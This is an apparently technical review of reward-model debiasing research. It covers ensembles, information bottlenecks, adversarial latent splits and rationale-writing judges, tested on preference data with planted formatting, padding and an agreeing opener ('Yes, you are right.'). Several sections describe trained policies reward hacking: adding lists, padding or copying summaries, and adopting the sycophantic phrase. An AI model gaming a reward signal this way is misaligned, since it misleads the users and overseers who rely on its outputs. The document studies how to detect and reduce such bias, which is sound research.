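Both of these rules work well against an error that only one member makes. Suppose three members agree about a response, except that one of them adds 3 undeserved points for a bulleted list. The mean rises by 1, while the minimum doesn't change. The variance is 2, so at λ = 0.5, the setting Coste and colleagues preferred for best-of-n, the penalty is 1 and cancels the rise in the mean.

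Now suppose the three members add 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 for the list. The mean keeps a bonus of 1.0 and the minimum keeps 0.9. The variance is only about 0.007, so the penalty removes about 0.003. Removing the whole bonus would require a λ of 150, and at that setting the penalty for any real disagreement about quality would outweigh the rest of the score.

The worst-case and variance rules also need the members' scores to be comparable. The ranking loss does not fix the overall level of a member's scores, so one member may score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. The minimum is then that member's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

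### How well ensembles have worked

Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and treated its score as the true reward. They trained five ensemble members on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the examples. In half of the comparison, they flipped 25 percent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people.

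In this setting, the true reward did not decline with best-of-n under the worst-case or variance rule, even at n = 12,500. Under the mean rule, it did decline when the labels contained flips. With PPO, the worst-case and variance rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final true reward.

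Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, and an ensemble can make use of this disagreement. In a summarisation task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy in 85.3 percent of comparisons on average. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining won 87.3 percent, and one with separately pretrained members won 90 percent.

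Even in the separately pretrained ensembles, however, the reward models shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five kinds of reward hacking that survived. One involved lists, which appeared in about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the assistant dialogue data. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained a list. When the policy was trained for summary quality, its summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When it was trained for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers.

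The evidence from lists is slightly ambiguous. Training on single members produced the same rise to about 50 percent for three of the five, and the published comparison uses only the mean rule. The minimum might have done better if the other two members gave lists a smaller bonus, but Eisenstein and colleagues generally found small differences between the rules. They point out that disagreement gives poor warning partly because ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for responses like those in the training data, while optimisation moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

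### Random noise and planted bias

The 25 percent label noise in Coste and colleagues' experiments is very different from a planted bias, because a random flip is as likely to favour a response with a given phrase as one without it. The ensemble members therefore learn no consistent bonus for the phrase from the flips. They fit the mislabelled pairs in different ways, giving the variance penalty a spread of scores to act on. In the PPO runs, the variance between members started much higher with flipped labels than without them.

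A planted phrase biases every ensemble member in the same direction. At the 80 and 20 percent rates, the best-fitting bonus for every member is ln 16, or 2.77. Even if each member had its own 10,000 pairs with γ = 0.2, the variance between their bonuses would be only about 0.014, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would remove 0.007 of the bonus. The smallest of five such bonuses would still average about 2.63. Members that learn from the same pairs, as Coste and colleagues' did, would differ even less.

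The gold-model design also cannot detect a bias that reaches every ensemble member through the labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, for example, every member trained on its labels learns to overrate them too, and the experimenter then counts the longer answers as an improvement in true reward.

A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of an ensemble on a planted text feature. The closest work is theoretical. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of each member into a shared part c and a part u that is the member's own. For J members whose own errors are independent and equally large,

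variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Here the ensemble uses the mean rule, and disagreement is the variance between the members' scores. Adding members shrinks only the second term of the first formula, and the shared error does not appear in the second formula. If 5 percent of a policy's responses contain a planted phrase and every member adds 2.77 to the score for it, the shared error has a variance of 0.37 and adds nothing to the disagreement. More generally, if the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance as much as 1.7 independent members would, and a hundred reduce it as much as just under two would.

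Selecting the best of n responses makes the remaining error worse. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v · ln n) on average, apart from a constant for each prompt. Here v bounds the spread of the ensemble's error. Going from n = 4 to n = 64 raises this limit by a factor of 1.7. Their simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and n supported the theory.

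They also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If any amount h is added to the true quality of a response and subtracted from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. For example, if three members each add 1 point for a list, their scores are the same whether that point is an error or lists really deserve it. A developer needs some outside measure of quality to tell these cases apart.

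The mechanism therefore predicts that an ensemble trained on planted data would have nearly the same accuracy gap as its average member, under any of the three rules. The ensemble could do better if its members learned from datasets collected in different ways. If α were 50 percent for the phrase in one member's data, that member would learn no bonus for it, and the worst-case rule would remove most or all of the others' bonus.

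### Compressing the representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit how much a single reward model can know about a response. Their method uses an information bottleneck, a technique that compresses an input while keeping what helps to predict some target, in this case the preference label. An encoder converts the response into a set of latent variables, each with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The model then draws a random value for each variable, and a small network computes the reward from these values. The training loss is

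loss = ranking loss + λ · (KL for the chosen response + KL for the rejected response)

For one latent variable, the KL term is

KL = ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This cost is zero when m = 0 and s = 1 for every text, in which case the variable is noise that contains no information about the response. To record any such information, the encoder has to change m or reduce s, and both raise the cost. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), an extended version of the work, keeps the same objective.

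The bottleneck pushes the encoder to drop a phrase that appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, because storing it increases the KL penalty without improving the predictions. A planted phrase does improve them. With the 80 and 20 percent rates, and responses that are otherwise equal, the bonus of ln 16 lowers the ranking loss by an average of 0.32 per contaminated pair. Suppose the encoder stores the phrase in one latent variable, with m = 1 when it is present, m = −1 when it is absent, and s = 0.3. Random draws from this variable shrink the reduction by about 0.02, to 0.30. The KL terms add up to about 2.5 for the pair. At λ = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used when they ran InfoRM, they add 0.25 to the loss, so storing the phrase still lowers the total loss.

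The margin is small, and the phrase improves predictions less when the content already predicts most labels, so a strong bottleneck might drop it. But it might drop any weak sign of quality for the same reason. The bottleneck favours whatever improves predictions most for the least information, and a fixed opening phrase takes about as little information to store as any feature could. Li and colleagues similarly object that nothing in InfoRM's objective constrains the biased attribute, so compression cannot guarantee its removal.

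Miao and colleagues' own experiments do not settle the matter, because neither set included a feature that the researchers knew to be irrelevant and had tied to the labels. The first set used a gold reward model, with and without 25 percent random label flips. True reward kept rising with InfoRM but eventually fell with an ordinary reward model. The second set used human labels, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. It preferred the InfoRM policy in 43.1 percent of cases and a policy trained on a variance-penalised ensemble in 23.8 percent. An ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ensemble of ordinary ones by 48.7 to 15.6 percent, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors. Yang and colleagues later saw a policy collapse when they trained it on InfoRM for mathematics.

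InfoRM also provides a warning signal during policy training. Miao and colleagues cluster the policy's responses in the latent space, measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model, and sum these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the sum jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. This check could easily miss a planted phrase. If the starting model already uses the phrase occasionally, responses containing it have close neighbours among the starting model's outputs, however common they become.

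### Two latent parts and an adversary

Yang and colleagues' CausalRM extends InfoRM by dividing the latent variables into two parts. The causal part, with 128 variables, is meant to contain what determines the reward, and the non-causal part, with 512, is meant to contain everything else, such as length or an agreeable tone. The reward head is a single linear layer that receives only the causal part.

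A second linear layer, the adversarial head, is trained with its own ranking loss to predict from the non-causal part which response the labeller chose. A gradient reversal layer between this head and the encoder passes values forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the encoder is updated to make the head less accurate. If this works, the non-causal part ends up with no information about the labels.

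The encoder could satisfy the adversary by leaving the non-causal part empty. To discourage this, a decoder tries to rebuild the language model's original internal vector from both parts together, and the loss includes the squared error. Each part also has a KL term like InfoRM's. With the published weights, the encoder minimises

ranking loss + 0.001 · (KL of causal part + KL of non-causal part) + 0.001 · reconstruction error − 0.05 · adversary's loss

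The language model and all the added components train together for one pass through the data. On the same hardware, training took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for an ordinary reward model.

### Why the phrase should end up in the causal part

CausalRM receives no bias labels, so it can separate features only by how they behave in training. The adversary removes information that predicts the preference label from the non-causal part, and the ranking loss moves that information into the causal part, which feeds the reward head. A planted phrase predicts the preference label, so both the adversary and the ranking loss push it towards the reward head.

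The InfoRM example gives rough estimates of these effects. If the encoder stores the phrase in the causal part, the ranking loss falls by 0.30 and the KL terms add 0.0025. If it stores the phrase in the non-causal part, the KL terms add the same amount, the ranking loss does not improve, and the adversary's loss falls by 0.30, which raises the encoder's loss by 0.015. The encoder's loss is therefore about 0.315 lower per contaminated pair when the phrase is in the causal part. The reconstruction term doesn't change this, since the decoder can read the phrase from either part.

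Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are recoverable under certain conditions. The data must come from several environments, and the irrelevant features must change between them while the link between causal factors and reward stays the same. The learned representation must also have the same distribution in every environment. A phrase whose frequency changes between environments then cannot remain in the causal part, because it would make the distribution differ. The proof does not explain the result of the planted-phrase experiment, because the rates of 80 and 20 percent applied to the whole training set and the loss contains no term that compares environments.

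*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what other information a method could use. In the first setting, the developer has a measured stand-in for the irrelevant feature, much like a bias label. In the second, the developer has no stand-in, but several labellers judge the responses, each relying on a different set of factors. If one labeller responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues prove that a model can recover the shared factors if each labeller's reward is a linear function of the factors and the labellers vary enough.

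The shared factors are the right ones only if every labeller uses all the real signs of quality and no irrelevant feature influences all the labellers. Ng and colleagues state that a spurious factor cannot be distinguished from a true one if every labeller considers it. A phrase planted at the same rates throughout a dataset is such a factor. An experimenter could test the method fairly by planting the phrase only in some labellers' pairs, but Ng and colleagues' experiments use the first setting, with the stand-in.

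CausalRM nevertheless had the highest accuracy of the methods Yang and colleagues compared on a planted phrase. Something in its training must have limited the phrase's influence, or improved the model enough to make up for it.

### What the ablations measure

Yang and colleagues removed the components of CausalRM one at a time and repeated the planted-phrase test. They did the same on mathematics data with no planted bias. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on test pairs from the same source as the training data.

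| Version of CausalRM | Dialogue, planted phrase | Mathematics, no planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| No reconstruction | 70.2 | 68.5 |
| No KL term on the causal part | 70.1 | 67.3 |
| No adversarial head | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| No division into two parts | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| No KL term on the non-causal part | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| Neither KL term | 46.0 | 60.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the adversarial head is crucial for ignoring irrelevant features. Removing it lowered the score by 3.3 points on the planted test, but also by 3.1 points in mathematics. The head may therefore just make the reward model more accurate in general, although the comparison is loose because the tasks and base models differ. The ablations don't include a clean test of each dialogue version, which would help separate the two explanations.

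The fall to 46.0 percent without either KL term can't be due to the phrase alone. With independent draws, exactly one response has the phrase in 42 percent of the test pairs, and a model that always picked that response would get half of those pairs right. If it matched the full method's clean accuracy of 72.3 percent on the remaining pairs, it would score about 63 percent overall. The actual score is worse than guessing, so removing both terms must have damaged the model's judgement more generally.

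Yang and colleagues describe the version of CausalRM without the second part as equivalent to InfoRM, and its scores match those of their InfoRM baseline exactly on every benchmark. That baseline used a KL weight of 0.1, compared with 0.001 in CausalRM, whose accuracy already fell when they raised the weight on its causal part to 0.01. If the two sets of scores come from the same run, the version without the second part could have lost 3.8 points on the planted test because compression was weighted 100 times more heavily, not because the second part was missing.

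## Experiments with planted formatting and padding

Zhang and colleagues ran the first detailed experiments with planted bold type and lists. They varied the number of planted pairs, measured how strongly reward models picked up the bias, and then tried to remove it.

### A few hundred pairs are enough

They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 had rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They drew two pairs per prompt and deleted every pair in which either response contained formatting, leaving 71,600 pairs. They then added the planted pairs described earlier, in which a formatted response always beats its unformatted copy. Open models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 wrote the responses.

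Every reward model started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for one epoch. For the test, Zhang and colleagues made 200 matched pairs for bold type and 200 for lists by the same procedure. The win rate is the percentage of these pairs in which the formatted version scored higher. In every row of the table except the first and last, the bold and list columns come from separate reward models.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the base set | Approximate number | Bold win rate (%) | List win rate (%) |
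|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5 |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 1,500 | 83.0 | 80.0 |

A hundred planted pairs raised the win rate for lists by 20 points. Training took about 560 steps of 128 pairs each, so roughly five out of six steps contained no planted pair. Bold type needed more planted pairs, but its win rate rose by 22 points between 250 and 500 pairs.

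A win rate based on 200 pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points near 50 percent and 2.3 points near 88 percent. The jump for bold type is much too large to be sampling error, but the differences between the win rates of 74.0, 77.5 and 79.5 for lists could well be chance. The 57.5 percent win rate for bold type without any planted pairs is only about two standard errors above 50. Zhang and colleagues took it as a sign that deleting formatted data does not fully remove the bias. They may be right, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses bold type in 54 percent of its own answers to a standard set of prompts, and a reward model built on it could inherit the preference. But the same reasoning would predict a preference for lists, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses in 68 percent of its answers, and the win rate for lists was only 51.0.

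The win rate measures how consistently a reward model prefers formatting, but not how strongly. Both texts in a test pair have the same content, so even a tiny bonus decides the comparison. A model that always added 0.05 points for bold type would have a win rate of 100 percent, yet with a KL penalty at β = 1 it would make a policy only about 5 percent more likely to choose the bold version. A model that added 2 points on half the prompts and subtracted 2 on the other half would have a win rate of 50 percent and look unbiased. The accuracy gap has nearly the opposite weakness, because it misses any bonus too small to overturn a real difference in quality. Also reporting the average score difference between the matched texts would avoid both problems.

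When Zhang and colleagues planted bold type and lists in equal amounts, the preference for bold type tended to dominate, so they used twice as many list pairs. The resulting model had similar win rates for the two features, 83.0 and 80.0 percent. Equal numbers of pairs therefore may not plant equally strong biases, even when the pairs are built in the same way.

### Removing natural and planted formatting together

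For their debiasing experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the natural formatting in UltraFeedback and added the planted pairs. They compared an ordinary reward model, another trained only on pairs without formatting, and the two-head model they had adapted from ODIN. Li and colleagues later used the same design to test DIR, their method based on mutual information.

The table gives win rates on matched pairs, where 50 is ideal, and accuracy on a filtered version of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. All figures are percentages.

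| Test | Ordinary training | Formatted pairs deleted | Two-head model | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold win rate | 89.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| List win rate | 92.5 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| RewardBench: chat | 98.3 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 93.0 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 71.4 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| RewardBench: safety | 83.1 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 85.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 92.2 |

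Deleting the formatted pairs removed the bias but also lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench, by 6.1 points on average. The deletion removed 57 percent of the data, which would probably lower accuracy whichever pairs were deleted. The model would also never have seen a formatted response, though many good answers have formatting. Deleting 57 percent of the pairs at random would have shown how much of the loss came from the smaller dataset.

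The deletion result also roughly shows how much win rates vary for reasons other than the method. Its training data should closely resemble the filtered base set of the first experiment, since both are UltraFeedback without formatted pairs. Yet the two win rates for bold type were 57.5 and 49.0 percent. The gaps between 49.0, 50.5 and 51.2 in the table are not meaningful because they are much smaller than that 8.5-point difference.

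The two-head model removed the preference with almost no loss of accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, it was 1.1 points less accurate on ordinary chat and 4.6 points more accurate on reasoning. It needed the reordered batches described earlier because bold type is rare, even with the natural cases included. About 2 percent of the rejected responses in UltraFeedback contain it, so a random batch of 128 pairs has only two or three, too few for a stable correlation. In a batch with dozens of formatted responses, the correlation penalty mainly constrains their average score. Good and bad ones can still score differently, so training puts less pressure on the model to ignore their quality.

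### How much of the bias was planted

Because the natural formatting stayed in the data, the untreated win rates of 89.0 and 92.5 percent reflect both natural and planted bias. Zhang and colleagues found lists in 34.2 percent of UltraFeedback's preferred responses and 23.3 percent of the rejected ones. If lists occur independently in the two responses of a pair, only the preferred response has a list in 26.2 percent of pairs, and only the rejected response does in 15.4 percent. When just one response has a list, the odds that it is the preferred one are therefore 1.7 to 1. Planted pairs amounting to 1.4 percent of the data, as in the first experiment, raise those odds only to 1.8 to 1. In the simple model used earlier, where the responses are otherwise equal, the best-fitting bonus for a list rises from 0.53 to 0.59.

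The planted pairs matter more for bold type. It appears in 3.25 percent of preferred responses and 2.00 percent of the others, so the natural odds are about 1.6 to 1. Planting another 0.7 percent raises the odds to 2 to 1. The bonus rises from 0.50 to 0.70, so most of it still comes from the unplanted pairs.

The win rates fit this estimate. The list win rate was 80.0 percent with both features planted in the filtered data and 92.5 percent in the unfiltered data. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about natural formatting bias than about planted bias. However, it loses the main advantage of planting a bias, because nobody knows how much of the natural association was justified. A list may win because it presents the steps of a procedure more clearly, and a method that removes the whole association also removes the justified part.

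### The DIR comparison

Li and colleagues conclude that DIR strikes a better balance than the two-head model. DIR's accuracy was 7.3 points higher on hard chat, 6.7 higher on safety and 2.5 higher on reasoning, but 4.2 points lower on ordinary chat. Both methods had win rates close to 50 percent, so the argument for DIR depends on these accuracy figures.

Those figures probably do not come from comparable training runs. All 18 numbers in the three comparison columns match those Zhang and colleagues had published, to the decimal. Zhang and colleagues name Llama-3-8B-Instruct as their base model, while Li and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later release, for all their debiasing experiments. Li and colleagues almost certainly copied the earlier results, because retraining three reward models from a different base would be very unlikely to reproduce all 18 exactly. They say the comparison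 uses the same experimental setup and do not mention rerunning anything.

The difference between DIR and the two-head model therefore reflects both the method and the base model. Training an ordinary reward model from Llama 3.1 on the same planted data would separate the two effects. If that model already scored around 80 percent on hard chat, DIR would have added nothing there. Without it, it is also unclear how much formatting bias DIR had to remove, although the planted pairs would very likely have produced a strong bias in any base model of this kind.

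The datasets may differ as well. Li and colleagues say they kept the 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.0. Zhang and colleagues reported the same number of pairs after deleting formatted ones. Two unrelated filters are unlikely to leave the same number, so at least one description is probably incomplete. The test sets are also uncertain, because 51.2 percent of 200 pairs is not a whole number. Either a pair tied or Li and colleagues used a different number of pairs. DIR's win rates were near 50 percent on planted formatting, but this experiment does not establish that DIR is more accurate than the two-head model.

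### A judge that writes its reasons first

The methods so far all produce a reward model that returns only a number. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a language model, Con-J, to read a question and two answers, write a short rationale and then name the better answer. Con-J gives no score, so it is not strictly a reward model, but it learns from the same preference pairs.

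Training begins with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. For each pair of answers, the model writes eight judgments, and a program sorts them by whether the verdict matches the label. Sometimes all eight have the same verdict, so Ye and colleagues also tell the model which answer is better, once truthfully and once falsely, and ask it to explain why. This produces one judgment with the right verdict (j⁺) and one with the wrong verdict (j⁻) for the same pair.

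The model then learns from these judgments through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(η · [ln(π(j⁺)/π₀(j⁺)) − ln(π(j⁻)/π₀(j⁻))])

where π(j) is the probability of writing judgment j, π₀(j) is its probability before training, and η is a constant. This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the score of a judgment defined by how much more likely it has become. Each judgment includes its rationale, so training changes the probability of the reasons along with that of the verdict.

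Training on the contrast between right and wrong judgments was essential to the model's accuracy. On mathematics questions, the untrained model picked the better answer 63.4 percent of the time. Training it only to imitate correct judgments raised this to 64.2 percent, while training it with DPO, which uses that contrast, raised it to 85.0 percent. An ordinary reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same pairs reached 84.8 percent. The two approaches are thus about equally accurate on mathematics without a planted bias, which makes any difference on planted data easier to interpret.

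### Planting style and padding in mathematics answers

For the planted-bias experiment, Ye and colleagues kept only mathematics pairs with a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one. They then planted a bias in a share γ of the training pairs in one of two ways.

For the format bias, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in simple, accessible language and the incorrect one in precise mathematical language, with instructions to leave the meaning and length unchanged. For the verbosity bias, GPT-4o restated the correct answer, and Ye and colleagues appended the restatement to the original. In their main description, they call this a rephrasing without new information, but in the published prompt they ask for a summary of the key points in a numbered format. The padding therefore adds a numbered list as well as length, and a model could learn to favour either one.

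The adversarial test reversed the planted bias. In the format version, the correct answer was formal and the incorrect answer was accessible. This is harder than adding a feature to the rejected response alone, because the changes to both answers mislead a biased model. In the verbosity version, the incorrect answer had the padding. The clean test used the original answers.

In this design, the planted style always identifies the correct answer in training, and so does the mathematics. By contrast, when an experimenter puts a phrase in 80 percent of chosen and 20 percent of rejected responses, relying on the phrase sometimes gives the wrong label. At γ = 1, a model can fit the labels equally well using either the style or the mathematics, and all the models reached more than 99 percent accuracy on the training data. Their behaviour on the reversed test then depends on which of the two signals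 is easier for them to learn.

A planted style can also keep a reward model from learning mathematics. Suppose the model has learned a bonus of 3 for the accessible style. In a contaminated pair where it otherwise scores both answers equally, the gradient has size 1 − σ(3), or about 0.05, instead of the 0.5 it would have without the bonus, so the model learns very little more from that pair about which calculation is right. At γ = 0.67, only the uncontaminated third of the data would still provide a strong signal.

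Con-J was more accurate than the ordinary reward model when both learned from biased data. Ye and colleagues also trained a version of Con-J that names the better answer without giving reasons. This version did significantly worse than the full one on the reversed test once γ exceeded 0.2 for format and 0.33 for verbosity. The two had similar accuracy on the clean test.

However, the clean average hid a difference between the two versions. After training with padding in every pair, the version without reasons was right on 47.1 percent of the clean test pairs in which the correct answer happened to be shorter, while the full version was right on 58.7 percent. Splitting a clean test by the natural value of the planted feature, in this case answer length, can thus reveal a learned bias without editing any test text, provided the feature varies enough on its own.

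### Why the reasons helped

Con-J writes its rationale before its verdict, so the probability of a verdict can be split up as

P(verdict | answers) = sum over rationales of P(verdict | rationale, answers) · P(rationale | answers)

Ye and colleagues argue that this spreads the influence of a biased label over two steps. A reward model can lower its loss by linking the accessible style directly to a higher score. Con-J also has to make the rationales for its correct judgments more likely, and the untrained model wrote those rationales. Rationales for preferring one mathematics answer will usually cite a method or a calculation mistake, and few are likely to cite simpler words. Training on them therefore strengthens attention to the mathematics even when the style alone would predict the label.

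Con-J's other advantage is that it generates text as the language model normally does, whereas the reward model needs a new head that starts from random weights. This makes it easier for Con-J to use knowledge from before the preference training. A further analysis of the reversed format test at γ = 0.33 supports this explanation. Before preference training, the language model had an accuracy of 85.6 percent on the cases where Con-J did better than the reward model, but 49.8 percent, no better than guessing, on the cases where Con-J did worse. Much of Con-J's resistance to the planted bias therefore seems to come from what the language model already knew. Con-J also learned from the biased data, since it beat the original language model on the clean test for γ up to 0.67.

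This protection may be weaker where the language model knows less or is itself biased. A model that already rates longer answers as more thorough could write a rationale that praises the padding, and that rationale would then bias the verdict.

The verdict does not always follow from the rationale, either. GPT-4o graded Con-J's judgments at several stages of training and found that the rationales became more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. In one published example, soldiers have to build 2,000 metres of line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three, so they need to build 475 metres a day for the remaining two. Con-J correctly picked 475, but its rationale described the other answer, 700, as "straightforward and accurate", so something other than the stated reason must have decided the verdict. Ye and colleagues suspect that the preference labels train the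 final choice more strongly than the reasoning. If so, longer training could gradually weaken the protection that the rationale provides.

### Checkable answers as ground truth

The reversed test on the mathematics pairs is easier to interpret than the formatting tests. A model that picks a wrong answer because it is longer or easier to read has made a mistake. It is less clear that a model is mistaken to prefer the bold version of an otherwise identical text, since bold type may help a reader find the main point.

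Preference labels cannot settle that question because the labellers may share the bias. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5 percent of Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, with ties counted as half. In a dataset of real chatbot conversations judged by human users, 38.8 percent of the preferred responses contained a list, compared with 31.7 percent of the others. A reward model that ignored formatting would disagree with some of these labels, and a test based on them would count those disagreements as errors.

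Checkable answers cover only questions with a definite solution, and they measure correctness but not clarity or tone. GPT-4o may also fix the mistake in the incorrect answer while rewriting it. The pair would then have no wrong answer, so an experimenter should check the final results again after the rewrite.

Labels can also be wrong, but other people can find the error. Ye and colleagues include a mathematics example that asks for the date 30 days before August 12, 2021. They mark Con-J's choice of July 13 over July 12 as incorrect, but counting back on a calendar gives July 13.

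## Experiments with planted agreement phrases

Four research groups planted a fixed opening phrase in their training data and called the resulting preference for it "sycophancy", a term that normally means telling users what they want to hear whether or not it is true. No two groups used the same combination of data, planting rates and tests, so their main results are not directly comparable.

### Agreeing with users who are right

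Wang, Zhao and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests the correct answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In each pair, the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is wrong. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response with 80 percent probability and in front of the rejected one with 20 percent probability.

These data contain only 1,727 examples, so the researchers added general dialogue data when they fine-tuned the starting policy, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained an ordinary reward model and two with the MMD penalty, which pushes the scores of responses with and without the phrase towards the same distribution. They used PPO to train policies against each reward model in three runs, and drew 50 responses to every test prompt.

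The published result is a percentage of test prompts: 92.67 for the ordinary reward model, 62.64 for the unconditional penalty and 19.78 for the conditional one. It is unclear what the percentage counts. The text first describes a check for whether the phrase appears in any of the 50 responses, and then describes the table as counting prompts where all 50 have it. If a policy uses the phrase equally often on every prompt, the two readings imply very different behaviour:

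| Reward model | Published figure (%) | Responses with the phrase, if "any" (%) | Responses with the phrase, if "all" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67 | 5.1 | 99.8 |
| Unconditional MMD | 62.64 | 2.0 | 99.1 |
| Conditional MMD | 19.78 | 0.4 | 96.8 |

Real policies probably treat some prompts differently from others. A policy that always used the phrase on some prompts and never on the rest would get the same figure under both readings. The conditional penalty performs best under either reading, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

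A lower rate is also not always better. The starting policy was trained on chosen responses, 80 percent of which contained the phrase, so it probably used the phrase in about 80 percent of its answers to such prompts. A reward model whose scores did not depend on the phrase would not reward the policy for changing that rate. If the conditional penalty brought the rate down to 0.4 percent, the reward model was probably penalising the phrase or something that went with it. If the rate was 96.8 percent, a small bonus remained, perhaps only 0.02. PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and at the optimal policy for that coefficient, a bonus of 0.02 is enough to raise the rate from 80 to 96.8 percent.

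The rate before PPO would help settle this, but the table has no row for the starting policy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also did not report how often the policies' answers were correct, so the experiment shows that the phrase's frequency changed, but not whether true reward did.

### The same phrase at nine settings

Li and colleagues planted the same phrase in HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled preference pairs covering many tasks and languages. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every combination of contamination rate (γ = 20, 40 and 80 percent) and placement rate (α = 30, 50 and 70 percent).

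Varying α is the main strength of this design. If exactly one response in each contaminated pair has the phrase, the best-fitting bonus is 0.85 at α = 70 percent, zero at 50 percent and −0.85 at 30 percent. These settings provide a bias in favour of the phrase, a control and a bias against it. A good debiasing method should bring the accuracy gap to zero in all three.

Li and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, InfoRM and their own method, DIR. They left out the MMD penalty because its code was not public. DIR receives a bias label for the phrase, while InfoRM only compresses the representation and receives no information about the phrase.

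Li and colleagues concluded that DIR was the most consistent and robust of the three, and it had the highest adversarial accuracy in eight of the nine settings. But the adversarial test adds the phrase to the rejected response, so a model can also score well by being biased against the phrase. The gaps below are adversarial accuracy minus clean accuracy, in percentage points. Li and colleagues published the accuracies but not these differences.

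| γ | α | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | +5.5 | +2.3 | +3.8 |
| 20% | 50% | −0.8 | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| 20% | 70% | −2.1 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| 40% | 30% | +2.9 | +2.2 | +6.5 |
| 40% | 50% | −2.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| 40% | 70% | −1.8 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| 80% | 30% | +8.4 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| 80% | 50% | −1.0 | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| 80% | 70% | −6.7 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for DIR. When the phrase was in most of the data and usually in the chosen response, the ordinary model lost 6.7 points on the adversarial test and DIR lost 1.0. DIR had the gap closest to zero only in this setting, while InfoRM had the closest in six settings and the ordinary model in two. The average absolute gap was 3.5 points for the ordinary model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM.

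At α = 30 percent, DIR's adversarial accuracy exceeded its clean accuracy by 3.8, 6.5 and 4.2 points. Its adversarial accuracy of 93.9 percent at γ = 40 percent was the highest in the experiment, but its clean accuracy was only 87.4 percent. The 6.5-point gap suggests that DIR had learned to penalize the phrase, a pattern that the training data reinforced.

DIR's gap of +4.1 at γ = 80 percent and α = 50 percent is harder to explain. The phrase carried no information about the label in that setting, yet DIR seems to have made the reward model penalise it. One possible cause is that DIR's estimate of the leaked information can fall below zero while its classifier is out of date. The reward model can then lower its loss by overcorrecting, which might turn a slight natural preference for the phrase into a penalty. No published experiment tests this explanation.

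InfoRM's small gaps are consistent with the earlier estimate of what a bottleneck does, though they are surprising for a method that isn't told about the phrase. In that estimate, with a KL weight of 0.1 and placement rates of 80 and 20 percent, storing the phrase added about 0.25 per contaminated pair to the KL penalty and reduced the prediction loss by 0.30. At α = 70 percent, with the phrase in exactly one response, storing it reduces the prediction loss by at most 0.08. If Li and colleagues used a similar weight, dropping most of the information about the phrase would have lowered the total loss.

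### Are the clean and adversarial pairs the same?

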